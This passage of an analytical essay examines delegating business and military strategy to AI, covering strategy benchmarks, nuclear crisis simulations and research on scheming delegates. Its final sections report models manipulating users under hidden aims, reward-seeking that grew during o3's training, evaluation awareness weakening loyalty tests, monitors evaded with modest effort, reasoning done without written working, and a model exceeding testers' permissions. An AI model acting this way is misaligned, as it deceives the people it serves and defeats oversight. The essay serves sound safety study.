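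Delegation can also benefit other people. In a collective-risk game, members of a group each choose how much to pay into a shared fund. If the fund misses its target, everyone may lose the money they kept, so they all want it to succeed but would rather others paid. Efforts to limit climate change have a similar structure. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2021), cited by Zhu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more. This may be because people who must instruct an agent in advance can't hold back later, when the others have already paid.

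A simple agent may be enough for this to work. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments in which a few players who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish people. They still consider it an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The die-roll results suggest that the answer depends partly on which instructions the system encourages. A dial marked "maximize profit" makes it easy to choose selfishly, and a different dial might make it harder.

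### When human judgement adds value

According to Zhu and colleagues, people lost money by interfering with the AI's proposals. In Kenya, whether owners gained or lost seems to have depended on how well they chose among the AI's suggestions. These findings are compatible because the value of human judgement depends on how good the suggestions are and how well the person tells good ones from bad.

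Suppose that every good suggestion earns a company €10,000, every bad one loses it €10,000, and rejecting a suggestion changes nothing. A careful manager accepts 70% of the good suggestions and 40% of the bad ones. A poor judge accepts 40% of the good and 60% of the bad. The average result per suggestion, in this invented example, would be:

| Share of suggestions that are good | Follow them all | Careful manager chooses | Poor judge chooses |
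|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +€8,000 | +€5,900 | +€3,000 |
| 50% | €0 | +€1,500 | −€1,000 |

With the better AI, even the careful manager does worse by choosing among its suggestions than by following them all, as people may have done in the trading game. With the worse AI, the careful manager profits from an otherwise useless adviser while the poor judge loses money, much like the two groups of owners in Kenya. The careful manager should follow every suggestion only if more than two thirds of them are good.

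This fits the theory that delegating a particular kind of decision can be worthwhile even when delegating every decision is not. A delegator still has to work out which row of the table matches her situation, and three differences between the experiments could help her do that.

One factor is the AI's skill relative to the person's. Zhu and colleagues had chosen an agent that beat people at the game. Nobody knows whether the Kenyan owners would have done better by following GPT-4 in everything, because no group did so. Removing the human does not guarantee success. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Otis and colleagues note that when Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business, it sold goods at a loss and gave some away.

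The AI's skill relative to the owner's also can't be the whole explanation. If an AI helped people simply by being better than they were, the weakest owners should have gained the most, but they didn't. Running a business and judging advice about it seem to require the same abilities, so the owners who most needed good advice were also the worst at recognising it.

The trading game also differs from running a food stall in whether anyone can check what a choice is worth before making it. Every chip has a definite value, so a program can calculate how much a swap would earn its user, but nobody can calculate in advance how many customers a stall will gain by cutting its prices.

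Local knowledge matters too. In the game, the important facts are the chips, their values and the offers made so far. The Kenyan assistant had only the information owners typed into WhatsApp, and few would think to mention everything that determines whether a discount is profitable, such as what the stall across the road charges. Owners had to use their own knowledge to reject ideas that didn't fit. Otis and colleagues suggest giving such assistants more of a firm's own data, which they call a promising direction but do not report testing.

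Researchers have tested these conditions only in part. Shaw and Nave varied the AI's accuracy at random in their puzzle experiments, so there is good evidence that accuracy matters when each question has one right answer. In the bargaining and Kenyan experiments, every participant had the same AI model, and neither experiment varied how easily people could check a payoff or how much the AI knew about their circumstances. Otis and colleagues compared stronger and weaker owners, but they couldn't assign past success at random, and the stronger owners may also have had more savings, better locations or other advantages.

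A retail chain could run the missing comparison by letting an AI system set promotions on its own in some randomly chosen branches and letting managers pick from its suggestions in others. Within each group, the system would get local sales records for half the branches. The experiment would take a few months and cost little, though the results might not apply to rarer decisions such as mergers.

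## Tests of language models as strategists

The business owners in Kenya chose which of the AI's suggestions to follow, so their results reflected their own judgement as well as the model's. If nobody filters the suggestions, the model's leanings determine the strategy. Researchers have looked for those leanings by having models choose between strategies, run simulated companies, and lead imaginary states through nuclear crises.

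### Seven strategic choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made seven leading models choose between two options for each of seven common tensions in business strategy, such as whether a company should offer something distinctive ("differentiation") or sell a standard product cheaply ("commoditization"). They varied the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the request, sometimes asking for pros and cons. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations.

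The models mostly gave the same answers whatever the company. They preferred differentiation to low prices, helping workers with AI ("augmentation") to automating their jobs, and long-term to short-term strategies. According to *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary by the University of Duisburg-Essen, the models differed noticeably only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. ChatGPT tended to favour exploring, while others leaned towards exploiting.

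Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion rather than the company's circumstances. Better prompts and richer background had limited effect. The newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief reports that detailed company context shifted the recommendations by only about 11%. When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended doing both, which is little help to a company that can't afford both a distinctive brand and the lowest prices in the market.

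The researchers blame the training text, in which words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive connotations and "commoditization" has negative ones. This is plausible, but it also suggests that the labels partly influenced the choices. A model might choose low prices more often if the option read "undercut every rival". The order of the options can also distort forced choices. Columbia Business School reports that ChatGPT and similar models strongly favour whichever option comes first, so experimenters who don't shuffle the order can mistake this bias for a strategic preference.

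### Whether a shared preference is a mistake

Nobody knew the right answers to these questions, so the uniform answers could have been good advice. Varying the advice helps only if it varies with the facts of each case. Suppose two thirds of companies do better by differentiating, and a short description doesn't show which ones. An adviser that always recommends differentiation is right 67% of the time, while one that recommends it in a random two thirds of cases is right only 56% of the time.

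The preference for long-term strategies becomes a mistake when the description contains a fact that should change the answer but doesn't. A company with three months of cash left, for example, may not survive long enough to benefit from a ten-year plan. The University of Duisburg-Essen says that the models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. This is the most worrying part of the study, though how bad it is depends on how clearly each case pointed to an emergency.

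One can also look for bias without knowing the right answer, by changing a single detail of a question and comparing the responses. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models favour AI over comparable alternatives when they give advice, includes a test that varied only the job title in requests for salary estimates, so any difference in the estimates had to come from the title. A company could do the same with its own strategy question, submitting it once with three months of cash and once with ten years' worth, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

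A model's agreement with human experts is limited evidence that its judgments are good. Csaszar and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model's ratings of start-up pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. They point out that without known outcomes, such agreement could mean that the model and the investors share the same biases.

### When rivals ask the same models

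Shared preferences weaken the safeguard of asking a second model. Suppose a board puts a yes-or-no question to five models, each of which is wrong 20% of the time, and follows the majority. If the models' errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If the models all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single model. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, but the trendslop results suggest that buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independent answers.

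There is a second problem when the people asking are rivals, like the retailers who all opened in the same town, and it can cost them money. Suppose five chocolate makers are choosing between luxury buyers, who bring in €60 million of profit a year, and bargain hunters, who bring in €40 million. Firms that choose the same group share its profit equally. Each firm asks an AI system, which recommends luxury buyers.

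| What the five firms do | Profit of each luxury firm | Profit of each bargain firm |
|---|---|---|
| All five follow the advice | €12 million | – |
| Four follow it, one doesn't | €15 million | €40 million |
| Three follow it, two don't | €20 million | €20 million |

The AI was right about which group is larger, but if all five firms follow its advice, each earns €8 million less than with an even spread. A firm earns the most if it correctly guesses the advice the others will get and does the opposite.

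The trendslop study doesn't show that this is happening. Five chocolate makers could each follow the advice to "differentiate" differently, without getting in each other's way. They would conflict only if the models also agreed on the details, such as which flavour or which city, and the study can't show whether they do because it only had them choose between two abstract options.

### Running a simulated company

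A model that recommends long-term thinking doesn't necessarily practise it. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight years and divides its research budget between an established technology, which initially brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one. Each year the model submitted 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research spending, and it could be fired for heavy losses or repeatedly missed forecasts.

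The simulation is well known, so a model might have memorised how to win. Allen and McDonald therefore replaced every distinctive name and rewrote the background. When they asked six models to explain the original simulation, four gave detailed and accurate accounts. None could offer any relevant advice when asked about the simulation under its new name.

The baseline was the first attempts of 249 MBA students. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. Several models from around early 2025, including o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the student average, but later models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 fell below it. They tended to protect the established business and underfund the new one. GPT-5 once stopped all research on the new technology, citing its "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

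The trendslop study, in which models favoured the long term and ChatGPT leaned towards exploring, also included GPT-5. So a model's abstract recommendations can be a poor guide to how it manages a budget. A delegator who interviews an AI system about its approach to strategy, as one might interview a human candidate, could be misled.

Whether the later models played badly depends partly on the goal. The overall score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, so two thirds of it rewards growth. GPT-5 made high profits, and an owner who cared only about profit would have ranked it higher. The standard instructions didn't say what to aim for, but when Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, so it hadn't simply misread the task. With the same instruction, o3-mini did much worse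 because it neglected the old business.

Newer models did not consistently do worse. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together, but o3 scored below the students and o4-mini scored above them. The difference may have more to do with how developers built the larger models than with when they released them. The comparison with students is also loose, because the students played unsupervised and their course had covered exactly this kind of technological change.

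In *CEO-Bench*, a longer and less tidy test, an AI agent starts a software company with $1 million and no customers, and tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales while tastes change and competitors improve.

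Most models went bankrupt or lost money. In the current results, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than they started with. All three finished behind a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes an earlier version, in which the program kept its prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers. It ended with $15.76 million, and three models beat it, including Fable 5 with $47.15 million. The comparison therefore evidently depends on how the researchers set up the simulation and the program's rules. The people who wrote the program also presumably knew more about the simulated market than a newcomer would.

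A model's best run can also be misleading. In the earlier version, GPT-5.5 finished one run with $21.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. The three runs averaged about $7 million, seven times the starting capital, but an owner with one company would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of losing it.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted less often and did worse when they ran inside Codex and Claude Code, products designed for programming. A model that does well in one product may therefore do worse in another.

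Simulations can also reward the wrong skill. *CEO-Bench* criticises an earlier test, Vending-Bench, because another language model played the supplier and an agent could win better terms with unrealistic promises. Vending-Bench's successor adds hostile suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Even a well-made simulation has payoffs set in advance. Csaszar and colleagues note that doing well in one doesn't demonstrate foresight about outcomes that are still uncertain.

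### Nuclear crises between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, which makes 21 games. Nine could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a scenario with an earlier deadline. On every turn, each model went through three steps:

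1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
3. It issued a signal, which is a declaration of what it would do, and chose an action, which could be different.

Neither side saw the other's signal or action until both had committed. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. They saw the options described in words, without numbers to rank their severity. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

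At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening strategic strikes, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% for threats, so press reports may mean either.) The models differed considerably:

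| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini started one all-out war, and did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 started two, both by accident, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

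Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

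Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

If deadlines had made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in games with a deadline. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne acknowledges that they belonged to particular scenarios, such as a fight for the regime's survival, so the stakes could explain some of the change. Either way, a ministry that had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have wrongly thought it cautious, as GPT-5.2's opponents did even with its full record available to them.

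The models' actions also often differed from their signals. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than it had announced once the conflict became serious. Bluffing an enemy is a normal part of strategy in a crisis, and it isn't evidence that a model would deceive the government it works for.

### How much the rules explain

This game rewards escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins outright. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, and if both launch everything at once, they destroy each other, but a one-sided nuclear strike can win. On the last turn, a side that is behind is certain to lose unless it strikes. A real leader in that position would also have to consider the aftermath, which the game leaves out.

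*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a reply in a personal newsletter, blames these zero-sum rules, under which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The roles may also have contributed. One leader was described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and some scenarios warned that "this opportunity may not come again". Claude quoted that phrase when explaining why it had to press its advantage.

Payne's best answer is that models behaved differently under the same rules. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. In the same crisis, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. So the rules can't be the whole explanation, but they may still explain why restraint lost. To find out, someone would have to change the scoring, for instance by counting any nuclear use as a defeat, and see whether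 Claude still escalated.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games shouldn't be treated as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure and a game between models is weak evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private.

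This is a strong objection to using the results to predict human wars. It matters less to someone considering delegating to a model, who wants to know about the model itself. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, that person has more reason to worry, because the model would have learned strategy from what governments say in public, without the private caution that has so far kept them from acting on it.

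### Comparisons with people

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Eighty years without nuclear war suggest they might. But as he points out, we would not be here to take comfort from that record if the worst crises had ended in nuclear war, and no human leader has faced a scoring system like this one.

The most direct comparison Payne cites is *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and couldn't portray meaningful differences between opponents. This result supports the worry about escalation without relying on Payne's scoring, but the models tested are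 now more than two years old.

### Which results newer models have overtaken

Findings about models' skill have gone out of date fastest. GPT-4 did poorly at Back Bay Battery, but within about two years other models did better. In *CEO-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol has replaced GPT-5.5 among the three models that made money. The finding that models failed to beat a simple program comes from mid-2026 models, so it may already be out of date. Still, GPT-5 did better than o4-mini on most tests but worse at managing a battery company, so a delegator can't assume that each upgrade brings a better strategist.

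It's harder to say whether newer models have the same preferences. The trendslop study and Payne's crises both used models that their developers have replaced, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a successor before Payne's other two models came out. A preference that comes from the training text could survive several generations, because new models are trained on much of the same text, but one that comes from later training could disappear or reverse with the next release. Payne has published the code for his game, so a defence ministry could run it on the system it uses, with and without a deadline, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

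## Evidence on scheming by a delegate

A scheming delegate recommends the worse option because it serves some aim of its own, and gives the delegator a different reason. A model that always recommends differentiation can also ruin a company, but it isn't scheming, because it gains nothing by doing so and hides nothing. Experiments show that an adviser with a hidden aim can sway people, but it is much less clear whether models acquire such aims without anyone supplying them.

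### Four causes of the same bad advice

Suppose a ministry asks an AI system which of two firms should build its payment network, and the system recommends Firm A, the worse one. It may have made an honest mistake about maintenance costs, or noticed that the minister likes Firm A. It may have learned in training that graders prefer the lower headline price. Or it may want Firm A's network for a reason it conceals, such as that the network would make the system itself hard to replace. The written recommendation could be identical in all four cases, so the useful difference is in what would change it:

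| Cause | What would change the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Honest error | Correct figures for maintenance |
| Flattery | A minister who prefers Firm B |
| Reward-seeking | A belief that graders want something else |
| Scheming | An expectation of being caught, or a Firm B that serves the hidden aim equally well |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that scores answers during training, an evaluator running a test, or a monitor watching the system at work. By this definition, a model that flatters purely out of habit isn't seeking reward, because it isn't thinking about a grader. The model that overstated its confidence to win a fee was seeking reward, though the researchers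 in that experiment had explicitly told it about the reward.

Reward-seeking and scheming can overlap. A model may seek approval for its own sake, or it may be a schemer that seeks approval so that it is less likely to be modified and can pursue some other aim later. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of model because they behave alike while someone is watching.

### Why a slant is hard to find in strategic advice

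Dishonest strategic advice is harder to detect than dishonest accounting. Someone can check an accountant's numbers against the bank's, but a respectable case usually exists for both options in a strategic decision, so a dishonest adviser need only stress one of them. If the payment network runs over budget in its fourth year, the system can blame inflation, and an honest but unlucky adviser could give the same explanation.

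In principle, statistics can separate a slanted adviser from one that is merely unreliable. In an invented example, the ministry makes 100 choices between Firm A and a rival, and Firm A is the better choice in 50 of them. Two advisers each get 20 wrong:

| | Noisy adviser | Slanted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly recommends Firm A | 10 | 16 |
| Wrongly recommends the rival | 10 | 4 |
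| Recommends Firm A in total | 50 | 62 |

The honest and slanted advisers are equally accurate, so an auditor can't distinguish them by an ordinary track record and has to look at the direction of their mistakes. If she accepts a 4% risk of accusing an honest adviser and wants an 80% chance of catching the slanted one, she needs 16 known mistakes, and should raise the alarm if at least 12 of them favour Firm A. At this error rate, she would need about 80 decisions to find 16 mistakes, which would take 160 years in an organisation that makes five decisions of this size in a decade.

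She also has to know which recommendations were mistakes, and with strategic decisions she often won't. She could instead count how often the adviser recommends Firm A, but that would take about 105 decisions and works only if she knows that Firm A deserves to win half the time. If it deserved to win 70% of the time, an honest adviser that was wrong in a fifth of cases would also recommend it 62 times in 100. An adviser could also slant its advice on a single contract and be honest about all the others, and then no count would reveal the slant.

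The ministry can get more evidence from a single decision by swapping the firms' names in the file and asking again. A system that misread the maintenance costs will now recommend Firm B, because the misread figures have moved to Firm B's bid. A slanted system will tend to stay with Firm A. The test is easy to repeat, but it reveals only the slant and not its cause. A system that flatters the minister or has read many favourable articles about the firm would also stay with Firm A.

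### Advisers with a hidden aim that researchers supplied

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI adviser about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

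All the advisers ran on GPT-4o. A neutral one tried to help. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. A third had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. Participants changed their minds as follows:

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
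|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised harmful changes of mind by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for personal problems. On a common scale for comparing percentages, Cohen's *h*, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large, both effects are 0.68. (The paper's summary gives 62.3% and 35.8% for purchases, which would make that gap about 27 points.)

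The list of tactics added almost nothing, except that it made the adviser more conspicuous. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the adviser had only the aim. Yet 87% of people whose adviser had only the aim called it helpful about purchases, so a company that judges its AI adviser by user satisfaction would have kept it.

Participants chose among unbranded products in imaginary purchases, so they lost no money by choosing badly. An executive deciding on a merger would have more reason to be careful. But participants could check each option against a stated budget and list of requirements, and executives rarely have criteria that easy to check when judging a merger.

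*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study from Google DeepMind that tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants stated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model and stated it again. They then had chances to act on it, including with real money.

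The model had a covert goal in both versions. In one, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information. This is stricter than Sabour and colleagues' comparison with an adviser that was trying to help.

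Gemini manipulated people when told to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that the results differed between the three domains and between countries, and they advise testing a system in the setting where people will use it. They did not test corporate or military strategy, so the size of the effect there is unknown. They also found that the number of manipulative tactics in the model's messages didn't consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A firm that scans its adviser's messages for false urgency or flattery could find little and still do what the adviser wanted. Some of the change may have come from honest arguments, though, because the measure of success counts any change of mind.

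Warnings can help a great deal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw labels in the chat window that marked manipulative passages and gave the incentive behind them, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim. However, the researchers had written that aim themselves, and a delegator who already knew her adviser's aim would have little need for the labels.

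Outside the laboratory, the company that sells or runs an adviser could give it an aim in the same way, through instructions its users never see. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on simulated users and found that the tactics of one, DeepSeek-V3.2, shifted markedly with such instructions, for better as well as worse. Models also played the users and judged the conversations, so the exact scores deserve little weight. A ministry can therefore end up with a disloyal adviser even if AI systems have no aims of their own. In that case the disloyal party is the supplier, and the ministry can deal with it through contracts and audits, as it would with a consultancy that took commissions.

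### Whether training produces such aims

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, teaches the model to serve the grader instead of the people it works for. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and proceeded in four steps:

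1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two had swapped preferences.
3. They gave both copies programming work in which the model had to either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the task.
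4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

Both copies had read that one party wanted honesty and another wanted results, so a difference between them shows whose wishes counted for more. An earlier version of the method described only one party's wishes, and it failed because models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
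|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader valued promises, so it wasn't simply less honest. Its sensitivity to the grader grew during training, from a gap of 16 points to one of 78. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did on morally neutral questions of programming style, although the strength of this trend varied from test to test.

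The method seems sound, because it identified the right party when Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained models to please a particular one. But the main result comes from a single training run of a 2025 model, mostly on programming tasks, and the versions tested had not had the safety training that commercial products go through. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training reliably solves the problem. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores the same as a loyal model, so training has nothing to penalise. The researchers also point to signs of the problem in newer models, such as early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check.

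This matters for strategy because nobody training a model can wait five years to see whether a plan worked, so the grader has to judge how the plan reads. A reward-seeking model would learn to write plans that read well. Such a grader could miss many errors, since the consultants' advice became both more coherent and more often wrong when they used GPT-4.

None of this amounts to scheming. The late version of o3 aimed to score well on its current task, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have accepted a lower score to pursue a longer-term goal. A delegator can manage a reward-seeker, up to a point, by changing what earns approval, but that wouldn't work on a schemer, which would adapt to the new standard and keep its goal.

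### METR's reasons for rating the risk low

A ministry can't retrain its supplier's model on invented documents, so it mostly depends on what the developer reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other things, whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm because their aims differ from those of the people they work for. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

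Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone undetected. It gives four reasons for the last claim: experience with earlier models, trials with deliberately adversarial training, knowledge of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It says each reason alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

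Several moderate reasons add up to a stronger case only if they can fail separately, just as asking several models helps only if their errors differ. Checks that all depend on the model not noticing a test could fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect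 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

METR's agreement offers a delegator only limited reassurance. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to tilt one ministry's choice of payment network, and reassurance based on models' limited ability won't last as they improve. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors would have noticed almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find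 this very hard.

That conclusion depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, which they now need to do less. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in tests that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper on this work, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

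### What a test is worth if the model recognises it

In the same round of work, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. An alignment test checks whether a model does what its developers and users intend, often by giving it an incentive to do something else.

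The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it. A model that always wonders about this may also behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for an earlier Claude model, but that comes from different tests, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The tendency also has an innocent reading. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Anthropic's researchers compared a similar tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to people behaving better when they think someone is watching.

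Even an innocent tendency makes good test results less informative. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 3% chance that its delegate is disloyal, which is above the break-even point of 1% in the earlier example. It sets a trap that would catch an unsuspecting disloyal system 90% of the time. If the delegate passes and could not have recognised the trap, the chance of disloyalty falls to 0.3%, and the ministry should delegate. But if a disloyal delegate would recognise the trap 96% of the time and then behave, a pass lowers the chance only to 2.9%.

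The delegate would have to pass 31 such tests in a row before the chance fell below 1%, even assuming that it recognises each test independently. If something about the ministry's tests always reveals that they are tests, no number of passes would be enough. This is close to a worst case, because the calculation assumes that a disloyal system behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

A system's suspicion that it is being tested distorts tests of competence much less than tests of loyalty. A system that can't read a balance sheet will misread it whether or not it suspects a test. A delegator can therefore still trust tests of competence while discounting tests of loyalty, and should be wary of a supplier who combines both into one safety score.

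Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what UK AISI's testers had allowed in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Good behaviour alone can't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict it.

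Researchers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings where people really use a model. Højmark and colleagues used training to change what models believed, because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a trap. They show GPT-5.5 doing so. A delegator has one advantage over both groups of researchers because her everyday requests are real. She can swap the names in one tender out of twenty, and the altered file will look like ordinary work.

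### The sceptical reading

Nobody has publicly shown a deployed AI system carrying out a long-term plot against the organisation it worked for. In the experiments on advisers, the researchers wrote the advisers' hidden aim. The o3 versions had no safety training and had been given thousands of false documents. A sceptic can accept every result so far and still conclude that scheming by a delegate is hypothetical.

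In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

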